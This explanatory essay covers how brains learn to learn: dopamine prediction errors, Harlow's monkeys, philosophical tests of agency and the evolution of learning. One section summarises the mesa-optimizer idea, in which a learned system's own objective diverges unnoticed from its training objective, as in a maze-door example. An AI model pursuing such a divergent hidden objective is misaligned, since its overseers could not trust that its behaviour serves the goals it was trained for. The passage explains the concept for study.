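# The brain as a learned learner: evolved plasticity and the question of where agency lies

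## What does it mean to say that brains have learned how to learn?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is learning that improves later learning. Someone who has played many video games, for instance, picks up a new one faster than a beginner does. Neuroscientists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the idea to the brain as a whole. Natural selection shaped the rules by which brains change with experience, and in each animal those rules shape the circuits that guide its behaviour. According to one influential theory, learning driven by the chemical dopamine also turns the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, into a second, faster learner. A brain would then be a learned learner, meaning a system whose way of learning came from an earlier process of learning or selection.

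### Plasticity and learning rules

Neurons pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. A signal affects the receiving neuron more when it crosses a strong synapse than a weak one, and experience can change these strengths, a capacity called synaptic plasticity. Most neuroscientists think that brains store memories mainly through lasting changes in synaptic strength, according to *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice*, a review of methods for watching single synapses in living animals. Some of the change is visible under a microscope as new dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron that receive signals. These appear early in learning, and about a third of the new spines form in clusters.

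What a brain learns depends not only on its plasticity but also on its learning rule, the procedure by which experience changes the learner. A simple rule might strengthen a synapse whenever activity there comes just before a reward. *Long-term potentiation*, a review of fifty years of work on the lasting strengthening of synapses, describes how the same kind of change does different jobs in different circuits. At one set of synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, it seems to support learning about episodes without any reward. At another set, it may support learning from reward.

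### Reward prediction error

The best-known proposal for such a rule in the brain comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn from rewards without being shown the right behaviour. Jensen (2023) sets out the usual terms in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*. At each moment an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (possibly zero) and moves to a new state. Its policy is the mapping from states to actions. "Agent" here means only whatever does the acting, and the mathematics does not require it to have goals in any richer sense.

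Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. A rat in a maze may take a wrong turn and reach the dead end many steps later, and it then has to work out which turn was the mistake. One solution is to learn a value for each state, V(s), which estimates the total reward still to come from there. The learner can then correct its estimates at every step instead of waiting for the end:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

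V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and r is the reward received in moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The reward prediction error δ is the difference between what the learner has just received or now expects and what it expected before.

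Suppose that a light comes on and, after a short wait, a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let all values start at 0, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. On the first trial, the only error occurs when the juice arrives, with δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and it raises the value of waiting to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from light to waiting produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 before any juice arrives, and the value of the light rises to 0.25. The juice now produces an error of only 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Because the light comes on at unpredictable moments, the value of the time before it is fixed at 0 in this example, so the error when the light comes on equals the light's current value.

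| Trial | δ when the light comes on | δ from light to waiting | δ when juice is due | V(light) afterwards | V(waiting) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After long training, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With practice, the error moves from the juice to the light, and a missing drop produces a negative error at the time the juice was due.

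Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, pointed out that dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave in much this way. In one experiment they reviewed, a monkey received juice for touching a lever after a light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its resting rate exactly when the juice should have come, although that was more than a second after the light and nothing else marked the moment. The neurons signalled how much better or worse things had gone than the animal had learned to expect, rather than the reward itself.

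This is the standard dopamine account. Dopamine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how many neurons respond or learn at once. The fibres that release it reach the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions, and end on the same dendritic spines as inputs from the cortex. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* describes the usual picture, in which sensory cortex supplies the cue, the lower part of the striatum carries the estimate of value, and dopamine alters the strength of the connections between them. The values V would then be stored in synapses, and δ would be the signal that changes those synapses.

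That signal is a single number. The neurons gave similar bursts for a morsel of apple and for juice, and Schultz and colleagues warned that a learner with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Other parts of the brain have to supply information about which reward arrived.

The evidence for this account is mixed. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count its central finding among the most replicated in neuroscience. Experiments on blocking add causal evidence. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the food is no surprise. But when experimenters used pulses of light to switch on the dopamine neurons of genetically modified rats, the animals did learn about the added cue. However, not all dopamine neurons carry this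 signal (even in the early recordings, only 55 to 80 per cent responded to reward), and in some experiments dopamine supports learning without any reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the account greatly or to abandon it.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) challenges the usual treatment of the learning rate α as a free constant. Burke and colleagues taught mice that a tone predicted sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed about 94 trials to learn, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed about nine, so both groups took roughly the same total time. Burke and colleagues explain this with a model in which each reward triggers learning about which cues came before it, rather than each cue triggering a prediction that the reward then corrects. They disagree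 with proponents of the standard models about which rule dopamine serves, but both sides accept that dopamine controls learning about cues and rewards. The argument about learned learners relies only on that agreement here.

### Harlow's monkeys

A rule of this kind explains how an animal learns that a particular cue predicts juice, but not how the animal gets better at learning. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson drew this distinction in 1942 (Thomas, 1999, *"Learning to Learn" in the 1940s*). He called improvement within a single task "proto-learning", and the gradual increase in the speed of that improvement from one task to the next "deutero-learning". He doubted that anyone could study deutero-learning by experiment.

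In a study the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949, rhesus monkeys saw two objects, one of which covered a piece of food. The objects changed places at random from trial to trial, but the food stayed under the same one. After a fixed number of trials Harlow brought out two new objects, and he continued this way for 344 problems. A monkey could only guess on the first trial of each problem, but after that it could find the food every time by staying with the first object if it had covered food and switching if it hadn't.

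Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that on the first eight problems Harlow's monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, and improved slowly from there. On the last 112 problems they were right on the second trial more than 90 per cent of the time. Harlow concluded that they had acquired a general ability to solve such problems rather than 344 separate habits.

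Other experiments that Medin reviews support this in part. Variety in training helped. In one study, monkeys that had 2,000 training trials on just six pairs of objects did no better on new problems than monkeys with no such training. The effect of reward also changed with practice. Early in training, monkeys did better on a problem when their first guess had been right, as expected if reward simply strengthened the choice before it. Later they did better when the first guess had been wrong. Medin nevertheless doubted that the monkeys had formed any complex abstraction, and thought they might be carrying over what they had learned about the feedback from expected rewards from one problem to the next. Whichever mechanism is right, practice on old problems had changed how the monkeys learned new ones, which is enough for meta-learning.

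The experiment involves two nested learning processes. In the inner loop, a monkey learns within a trial or two of a problem which object covers the food. Across hundreds of problems, it slowly learns how to find this out, which is the outer loop. When reward drives the outer loop and the resulting system can itself learn from reward, researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning.

### Levels of learning

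Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, extends the scheme beyond a single life. She describes learning at three nested scales: across generations through evolution, within a lifetime, and within a particular task. Learning at a slower scale makes learning at a faster one more efficient. Evolution might supply a basic grasp of how objects move, a lifetime's experience might teach someone how to find their way around cities, and an afternoon in an unfamiliar city might then be enough to find a certain restaurant. The table uses finer divisions and adds culture.

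| Level | Timescale | What it changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Many generations | How common different gene variants are in a population | Variants whose bearers left more offspring |
| Development under the genome's influence | Mostly from embryo to adulthood | The layout of one growing brain | Inborn learning rules, reward signals and starting connections |
| Learning through plasticity | Minutes to years | The strengths of synapses | Memories, skills and ways of tackling a type of task |
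| Fast learning by a trained circuit | Seconds to minutes | The circuit's activity, while its connection strengths stay fixed | Little, unless plasticity stores the result |
| Culture | Years to many generations | The practices of a group | Methods of learning that people teach one another |

Place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in one particular spot, illustrate how evolution and learning each contribute. According to Wang, the tendency to form these cells is inborn, but an animal has to learn which places they represent in each environment. LibreTexts' *Types of Learning and Biological Adaptation* states more generally that features of a type of problem that stay the same across many generations can become encoded in genes, while learning fills in details too variable or short-lived for selection to capture.

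The levels differ in kind. Natural selection "learns" only in a loose sense, since it changes a population without any individual having to remember anything. Development is really the step that turns what selection has kept into a working brain, not another learner. The prefrontal theory depends on the fourth row, activity-based learning, which is also the row that most needs evidence, because we cannot tell from Harlow's results whether his monkeys' quick solutions relied on changing activity or on rapid changes in synapses. Culture does not fit neatly into the stack either. For example, teachers advise students to spread their study over time instead of cramming, and this advice can change how a student learns without changing the student's genes.

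### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

AI safety researchers have terms for processes that produce other goal-directed processes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans or policies, for those that do well by an objective represented inside the system. A base optimizer is a search process that selects among systems by some criterion, called the base objective. If the selected system is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word that the paper glosses as "below"), and the objective it uses in its own search is its mesa-objective. A search can also produce something that isn't an optimizer, such as a bottle cap, which a designer found by searching for a way to keep water in a bottle but which does no searching itself.

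The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek either doors or red things, and it would behave the same way in training in both cases. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

Hubinger and colleagues take their example from evolution, which selects organisms, roughly, for how well they pass on their genes. In their view, plants merely carry out responses that selection has favoured, whereas human brains search for ways to reach their own goals. People seldom care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison only an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Researchers also disagree about which part of an AI system's training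 corresponds to evolution and which to a lifetime.

A learned learner need not be a mesa-optimizer, because it may learn without comparing plans. In Harlow's task, for example, an animal could learn efficiently just by staying with an object that brought a reward and switching otherwise. If the prefrontal theory is right, natural selection produced dopamine-driven learning, which in turn produced another learner, so the brain doesn't divide cleanly into one producer and one product.

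The monkey that reaches for the lever when the light comes on can be described in three ways. Selection favoured its ancestors because they left offspring, the learning rule adjusts its synapses according to whether rewards exceed predictions, and the monkey itself, as we would ordinarily say, wants the juice. These descriptions usually fit the same movement equally well, but a person who decides against having children acts on what they want without leaving offspring. If learning or selection produced a learner, whose goals does the learner's behaviour serve? The answer depends partly on whether selection, the learning rule and the animal can each have goals, and so on what makes something an agent.

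## What makes something an agent, and does learning matter to it?

People use the word "agent" for things as different as a thermostat and a person planning a holiday. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts behind this usage. They come from different fields, and something can be an agent in one sense but not in another.

### Four concepts of an agent

| Concept | What it requires | Passes | Fails |
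|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent | It does things, and does not merely have things happen to it | A beating heart | A species going extinct |
| Intelligent agent (from AI) | It senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response | A plant growing towards light | A wind-up clock |
| Rational agent (from economics) | Its choices fit a single ranking of the options | A bird that prefers seeds to berries, berries to grass, and seeds to grass | A bird that prefers seeds to berries, berries to grass, and grass to seeds |
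| Intentional agent (from philosophy) | Its beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour | A person who goes to the kitchen for a drink | A bacterium swimming towards oxygen |

In the minimal sense of agency, something acts when the immediate cause of its movement is inside it. A rat acts when it reaches for a lever, but not when a scientist lifts its paw. Extinction, likewise, happens to a species when its members die and is not something the species does. Many machines are agents in this minimal sense.

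Economists count a chooser as rational if we can give each option a number, its utility, so that the chooser always picks the option with the higher number. For the consistent bird in the table, we can use 3 for seeds, 2 for berries and 1 for grass. No numbers work for the other bird, because seeds would need a higher utility than berries, berries a higher one than grass, and grass a higher one than seeds. The numbers only summarise choices, so the bird need not calculate anything. The concept might exclude people if applied strictly, because human choices often seem to break the rules of rational choice theory, as Wilson notes in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name.

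Researchers disagree about which animals are intentional agents. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes views ranging from the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires to the claim that plants are literally intelligent. Okasha thinks some animals probably act on internal representations of their goals, because their nervous systems resemble ours and we share ancestors with them.

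Okasha thinks the "intelligent agent" of AI research comes closest to what biologists and philosophers mean when they call organisms agents. But single cells and the immune system also sense and respond, so this concept doesn't distinguish an organism from its parts. Okasha suggests that organisms have a kind of autonomy that none of the four concepts captures. This matters for brains because a brain region that adjusts its output to its input would count as an intelligent agent as easily as the whole animal does.

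### Organisms as agents, and evolution as an agent

Biologists often describe organisms as if they had goals, even when nobody thinks the organisms have such goals in mind. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist might say that they want the queen's offspring to grow up instead. Okasha considers a bee's nervous system too simple for the bee to literally want this. The bee is an as-if agent, something we can usefully describe as pursuing a goal whether or not it has one. The "goal" here is the behaviour's function, the effect for which natural selection kept it.

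Okasha distinguishes this way of talking, which he calls type 1 agential thinking, from type 2, which treats natural selection as the agent. Wilson illustrates type 1 with a cactus, which we can describe as trying to survive by growing spines to deter animals that would eat it. In a type 2 description, natural selection chooses the spines for the cactus. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, gives the popular version of type 2, in which "mother nature" picks the best traits and discards the worst.

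Okasha thinks biologists are often justified in treating an organism as an agent, but that treating selection as one tends to mislead them. Someone who pictures selection as a chooser may assume it always makes organisms as fit as possible, but Okasha finds no general theoretical reason to believe that. Biologists have to find out case by case how well adapted an organism is.

Functions and goals can also differ. A stag's antlers have a function but no goal, because they don't do anything by themselves. Even a behaviour's goal may differ from its function. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in a way that keeps the light around them roughly constant. Okasha points out that selection probably favoured the movement for something that goes along with light, such as safety from predators. If so, an experimenter could use a lamp to make the plankton move without making them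 any safer.

### Unity of purpose

When we describe an organism as pursuing a goal, we assume that its traits mostly work together, a condition Okasha calls unity of purpose. In a person, this requires that their goals not clash too badly and that their actions tend to further those goals. In an evolved organism, it requires that the different traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, the organism's fitness.

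Some male fruit flies show how this can fail. They carry a variant of the X chromosome that stops them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. These flies make far fewer working sperm than normal males, but the variant spreads because all their remaining sperm carry it. Most of the fly's traits help it reproduce, but this one helps part of its genome spread while making the fly less fertile.

A parasite can also cause the conflict. The lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp its jaws to the tip. A sheep is then more likely to eat the ant, and the fluke needs this to happen to complete its life cycle. The ant still looks for food in ways that help it survive, but its evening climb puts its survival at risk.

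Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, and selection would explain why. But we could not explain the killing as something the mouse does to leave more offspring, since she ends up with fewer.

Such conflicts are usually limited, because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them. So what helps one gene spread mostly helps the others, and treating the whole organism as an agent picks out a real pattern. Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. People often have conflicting goals, and we still regard them as agents. In some plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) stop the plant from making pollen. We could say either that these genes have their own goal or that the plant tolerates them. Okasha himself requires only approximate unity, so the condition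 can't supply a sharp cut-off. It is more useful for comparing candidates, such as an animal and one of its organs.

### Dretske's argument for learning

The cactus and the honeybee behave as if they had reasons. The philosopher Fred Dretske concluded in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that a creature has reasons of its own only if it learns. Lockery and Stich (1989) lay out his argument in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*.

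Suppose Fred walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is beer in the fridge. Neuroscientists could in principle explain every movement of his legs by nerve signals and muscle contractions. His belief then seems to have nothing left to explain.

Dretske replies that behaviour is a process in which some internal state C causes a movement M, and that this process has two kinds of cause. The triggering cause sets the process off, while the structuring cause explains why C leads to M and not to some other movement. Suppose a garage door opens whenever the day gets warm. The triggering cause is the rising temperature, which bends a strip of metal in a thermostat, closing a circuit that starts the motor. The structuring cause is whatever led someone to wire the thermostat to the door, perhaps a wish to let the dog out in warm weather. Dretske gives a more familiar example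 in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, where moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

In Dretske's view, learning can make an internal state's meaning part of a structuring cause of behavior. For example, a rat might get food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on.

1. Before training, some state C in the rat's brain occurs when the light is on. C therefore indicates the light, in the way that a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of strong growth. It does not yet make the rat press anything.
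2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food.
3. Because pressing pays only when the light is on, repeated rewards connect C to the pressing movement. States that have nothing to do with the light gain no such control.
4. C now causes pressing because it indicates the light. Dretske says that learning has recruited C, and that C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light.
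5. Something with a function can fail to perform it. If C occurs in the dark, it misrepresents the light as being on. Dretske therefore counts C as a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one, and he identifies the rat's desire for food with its tendency to form connections that lead to food.

Nerve signals still trigger each press, but the rat's belief and desire help explain why its brain has the connection. Lockery and Stich found that this sketch fitted well with what neuroscientists then knew about conditioning, most of it from simple animals. Step 3 could happen as the dopamine account describes, with reward prediction errors strengthening the right synapses.

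Dretske contrasts learned behaviour with instinct. One of his examples is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season and cause the change, but nothing that happened in this plant's life created that link. The plant inherited it from ancestors that left more offspring because they had it. Dretske makes the same point about an insect that flies towards light by instinct. Its internal state may indicate light, but the insect inherited the link between that state and its wings, so he does not think the insect's own reasons explain its flight.

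*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) raises several problems for this theory. If we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain their actions by their reasons, even though they had no history of learning. The same belief can also lead to many different actions. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may say nothing, insult you back or plan revenge, depending on what else I believe and want, so a trained link between one state, C, and one movement, M, explains very little of what I do. Ludwig's deepest objection is that C acquires its meaning only once it has come to cause M, so that meaning cannot be what made C cause M.

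These objections weaken Dretske's account of human beliefs more than his account of the rat. Lockery and Stich also thought his model was poor for human thought but useful for animal psychology. Even if the state's earlier correlation with the light fully explains the rat's behaviour, learning still connected that behaviour to something the state had indicated in the rat's own life.

### Does selection explain why an individual has its traits?

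Dretske's contrast between instinct and learning relies on an idea that the philosopher Elliott Sober defended in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). As Helgeson summarises it in *What selection can and cannot explain* (2013), Sober held that natural selection can't explain why an individual organism has its traits rather than lacking them. Sober compared selection to a school that admits only children who can read. The admission rule explains why everyone in the classroom can read, but not why any particular child can. To explain that, we would have to look at how the child learned.

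*No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions* calls this the Negative View and its denial the Positive View. The philosopher Karen Neander defended the Positive View by pointing out that selection works over many rounds and affects which new variants can arise. Suppose a useful trait needs mutation A and then mutation B, and B occurs once in a million births. If ten animals are born with A each generation, an animal with both will appear about once in 100,000 generations. If selection spreads A until a million animals are born with it each generation, an animal with both will appear about once a generation, so selection does more than sort animals that would have existed anyway.

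A defender of Sober can answer that this explains why such an animal exists, but not why this very animal has the trait. Without selection, its parents might never have met, and a different animal would have been born. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, notes that, oddly, what selection can explain would then depend on whether an individual could have had a different origin. He rejects the Negative View because he thinks it relies on a faulty test of explanatory relevance.

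If Neander or Birch is right, selection can explain why a particular insect flies towards light, and part of the explanation may be that similar states in its ancestors indicated something useful. Dretske could still reply that those states belonged to the ancestors, not to the insect. The dispute therefore weakens one argument for his view but does not refute the view, which still needs an explanation of why a creature's reasons must come from its own past.

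### Inborn behaviour that works well

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked Dretske why learning must set up the connection between a state and a movement, when evolution or a designer could do it too. Cofnas (2017), in *Innateness as genetic adaptation*, explains that the biologist Konrad Lorenz recognised two sources of the information that fits behaviour to the world, the history of the species and the experience of the individual, either of which could leave a creature well informed.

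*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* supports Dennett's side. A sensory state that always produces the same response may still carry information the organism needs to succeed. Researchers can check this by changing the information the state carries about the world while keeping its causal role the same. If carrying such information is enough for representation, a state can represent something without having been shaped by learning.

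Competent behaviour can make an animal look more thoughtful than it is. Portia spiders take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to study the ground before they set out. Okasha reports experiments suggesting that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view rather than planning. Piping plovers are a harder case. They pretend to have a broken wing to draw predators away from their young, and they adjust the act to where the predator is and how it moves. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau argued that a plover wants to lead the intruder away. Even if the display turned out to be inborn, it would seem wrong to class it with a flower changing colour. The difference may be the bird's flexibility, which learning often produces but which may also arise in other ways.

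### Which learning machines are agents?

If learning were enough for agency, many computer programs would be agents. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, agrees with Dretske that learning is necessary but argues that his conditions for agency are too weak. AlexNet, for example, is a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It is trained by supervised learning. For each picture, it assigns a probability to every category, and an algorithm compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the network's connections. AlexNet develops internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and these patterns produce the label "panda" because of that correlation, so it meets Dretske's conditions. Yet although it has a function, as a heart does, it doesn't seem to pursue a goal.

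Butlin compares it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. DQN received the image on the screen and the score, and chose moves of the joystick. Nobody told it the correct move. It estimated a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and corrected the estimate using

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward and Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next state. This is the same kind of error as δ in the standard dopamine account, applied to actions.

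Suppose a program is learning a game in which moving right scores 1 point and ends the game, while moving left scores nothing but leads to a place where the next move scores 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its estimate of the value of moving left rises with practice towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while its estimate for moving right stays near 1. The program comes to move left because doing so lets it score 10 on the next move. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour. AlexNet cannot learn it, because the label it gives one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

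On Butlin's account, an agent responds differently to different inputs, at least partly because it has learned to. The process that shaped those responses must also be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and work to increase a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of steps.

| System | Is it an agent, according to Butlin? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | Its outputs do not affect its later inputs |
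| A robot programmed to cross one particular maze | No | It does not learn |
| DQN after training, with learning switched off | Yes | Its moves still result from the right kind of learning |
| A copy of DQN's behaviour, trained by supervised learning | No | Its own training was not sensitive to later consequences |
| A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally no | Its choices do not change the situation it faces next |
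| A language model trained only to predict the next word | No | In training, its outputs do not affect its later inputs |

The hardest verdict to accept is that the copy of DQN is not an agent. It would play exactly as DQN does, so no one could tell them apart by watching, and someone who only wanted to predict their moves would have no reason to treat them differently. Butlin replies that whether an output is an action depends on how it came about. He also accepts that an exact replica of a human adult that formed by chance would not be an agent at first, the conclusion Ludwig found absurd.

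Harlow's experiment resembles the slot-machine case because his monkeys' choice between two objects did not affect which objects they saw next. A program that could learn only this task might learn quickly and still fail Butlin's test, so skill at learning does not guarantee agency.

Agency may also come in stronger forms. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency that is more demanding than Okasha's minimal concept. Butlin also thinks we may reasonably describe systems as acting for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search through possible futures.

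### Does agency require learning?

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues more directly that learning matters to agency. An agent must control what it does, and it has control only if the mechanism behind its behaviour belongs to it. Räz proposes that a mechanism comes to belong to an agent through learning. On this view, a newborn baby is not yet an agent and becomes one by acting on the world and noticing what happens.

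Räz illustrates this with a simple program that plays the defender in a game. An attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the defender has to block the attacker by moving the same way. The program starts without information about what the arrows mean. Successful blocks change the probabilities that link each arrow to a move, so the program's behaviour comes to depend more on its own experience and less on its designers' choices.

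The example shows how a system could gain control by learning, but not that learning is the only way. It is also hard to say where control begins. An animal does not learn its most basic learning rule, because it needs that rule before it can learn anything. If only learned mechanisms belong to an animal, everything it controls grew out of something that did not belong to it. But if an inborn learning rule can belong to the animal, it is unclear why an inborn behavior could not.

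Learning is therefore one important sign of agency among several, and the case that it is strictly necessary remains unproven.

### Tests for agency

Something that passes only the first two of these tests is an agent in much the same sense as a thermostat.

1. Does it do things, or do things only happen to it?
2. Does it sense its surroundings and change its behaviour in response?
3. Do its choices fit a single ranking of outcomes?
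4. Does it have unity of purpose, with its parts or behaviours mostly working towards one overall goal?
5. Does it do things because of what they lead to later, as a result of learning or reasoning that is sensitive to those consequences?
6. Did learning in its own lifetime connect its internal states to its behaviour because of what those states indicated?
7. Does it represent a goal, so that, for example, it stops working for an outcome that has lost its value?

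## Why did evolution build brains that learn, and how did learning affect evolution?

Many animals get by with little learning. Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Inborn behaviour can also be elaborate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and young mice raised by another species still dig like their biological parents. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) uses such cases to argue that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome lays down. If so, we need to explain why selection ever favoured learning.

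### When learning pays

Zador compares two imaginary species that are equally capable as adults. One performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to catch up. The first species will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month and it can breed sooner. Turney points out in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that learning also uses energy and depends on having the right experiences, which an unlucky animal may miss.

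Despite these drawbacks, learning can be an advantage when conditions change too fast for selection to keep up. Suppose a bird eats 100 berries in its life, and only red berries are nourishing in some generations and only blue ones in others. A bird with an inborn taste for red gets either 100 good meals or none. A bird that learns wastes five meals finding out which colour is good and then gets 95. If red is the right colour in 99 generations out of 100, the inborn taste does better, averaging 99 good meals to the learner's 95. Learning does better if red is right in only 60, because the inborn taste then averages 60 good meals.

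Conditions also have to stay the same long enough for a lesson to be useful. If the colours swapped after every ten berries and the bird needed five berries to learn each change, it would choose correctly only half the time, no better than guessing.

Some mistakes are also far more harmful than a missed meal. An animal that has to be bitten to learn about snakes may die from the bite. One that avoids all snakes from birth loses little, even if most snakes are harmless. Selection should therefore favour learning mainly about things that differ between generations or places, stay fairly steady within a lifetime, and are safe to get wrong a few times.

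### What fits in a genome

The size of the genome also limits how much of a brain can be inborn. Zador estimates the shortfall for humans:

1. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which gives about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte.
2. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 synapses each, and so at least 10¹⁴ synapses.
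3. Picking out one target neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits.
4. A full list of connections would therefore take about 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

The list leaves out the strengths of the synapses, which would need even more bits. The small worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so the same method gives a list of under 60,000 bits, and the problem does not arise. Worms of one inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

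Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, the genome of an animal with a large brain has to hold rules for growing connections instead of a list of them. These rules can work without learning. A single rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can wire up any number of neurons without any experience, and the retina gets much of its wiring from rules of this general kind. The bottleneck therefore doesn't settle how much of a brain's wiring comes from development and how much from learning.

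The size of the human genome is not a fixed limit either. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times larger, although even that would be about 15,000 times too small to list every connection in a human brain. Zador suggests that a small genome may even help, because rules that have to work in many parts of the brain are more likely to work in new situations as well. People who doubt that AI training resembles evolution also cite the bottleneck created by the genome's limited capacity.

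### The age of the dopamine system

Vertebrates inherit a dopamine system that is probably over 500 million years old. Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about that long ago. Their basal ganglia, the group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, have the same main parts as a mammal's and much the same connections. Dopamine neurons send fibres to the lamprey's striatum, as they do to ours. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of all living vertebrates already had this circuit.

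However, researchers cannot tell from anatomy what the ancestor's dopamine neurons signalled, and most recordings of reward prediction errors come from monkeys, rats and mice. The prefrontal cortex is also much younger than the circuit. It is part of the neocortex, a layered sheet of tissue that only mammals have, and whose basic organisation was in place by about 100 million years ago. If dopamine does train the prefrontal cortex to learn, an old learning system has extended to a newer part of the brain.

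Insects also use dopamine in learning, but in fruit flies separate groups of dopamine neurons respond to rewards and to punishments. Each group changes connections in its own part of the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells. If experimenters switch on reward neurons while a fly smells an odour, the fly later approaches that odour, and if they switch on punishment neurons instead, the fly later avoids it. In honeybees a related chemical, octopamine, signals sugar rewards. The standard account, in which dopamine carries a single number that signals "better than expected", therefore doesn't apply to every animal that has dopamine.

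### The Baldwin effect

Once animals could learn, their learning could affect which genes spread. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin was one of three people who independently proposed this in 1896. In *A new factor in evolution* (Baldwin, 1896), he imagined creatures that held objects with the thumb on the same side as the fingers. Some of them learn to grip with the thumb opposite the fingers, which is so useful that the young that cannot learn it die. The survivors' descendants can learn the grip too, so the species lasts long enough for chance variations to arise that make the grip easier or partly inborn. Selection spreads these variations, and the grip eventually becomes an instinct.

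The Baldwin effect has two stages. Selection first favours animals that can learn something useful. If the same thing remains worth learning for many generations, selection can then favour genes that make it inborn, because an instinct is quicker and more reliable than learning.

The result looks like the inheritance of acquired characteristics, the theory associated with the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, but comes about differently. Turney's example is an animal that stretches its neck to reach leaves. On Lamarck's theory, its offspring would have slightly longer necks because of the stretching. In the Baldwin effect, the offspring inherit only the ability to stretch, which keeps the population alive while genes for longer necks arise by chance and spread by natural selection. Lamarckian inheritance of a learned skill would need a process that worked backwards from changed synapses to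 the DNA changes that would produce them, and biologists know of no such process.

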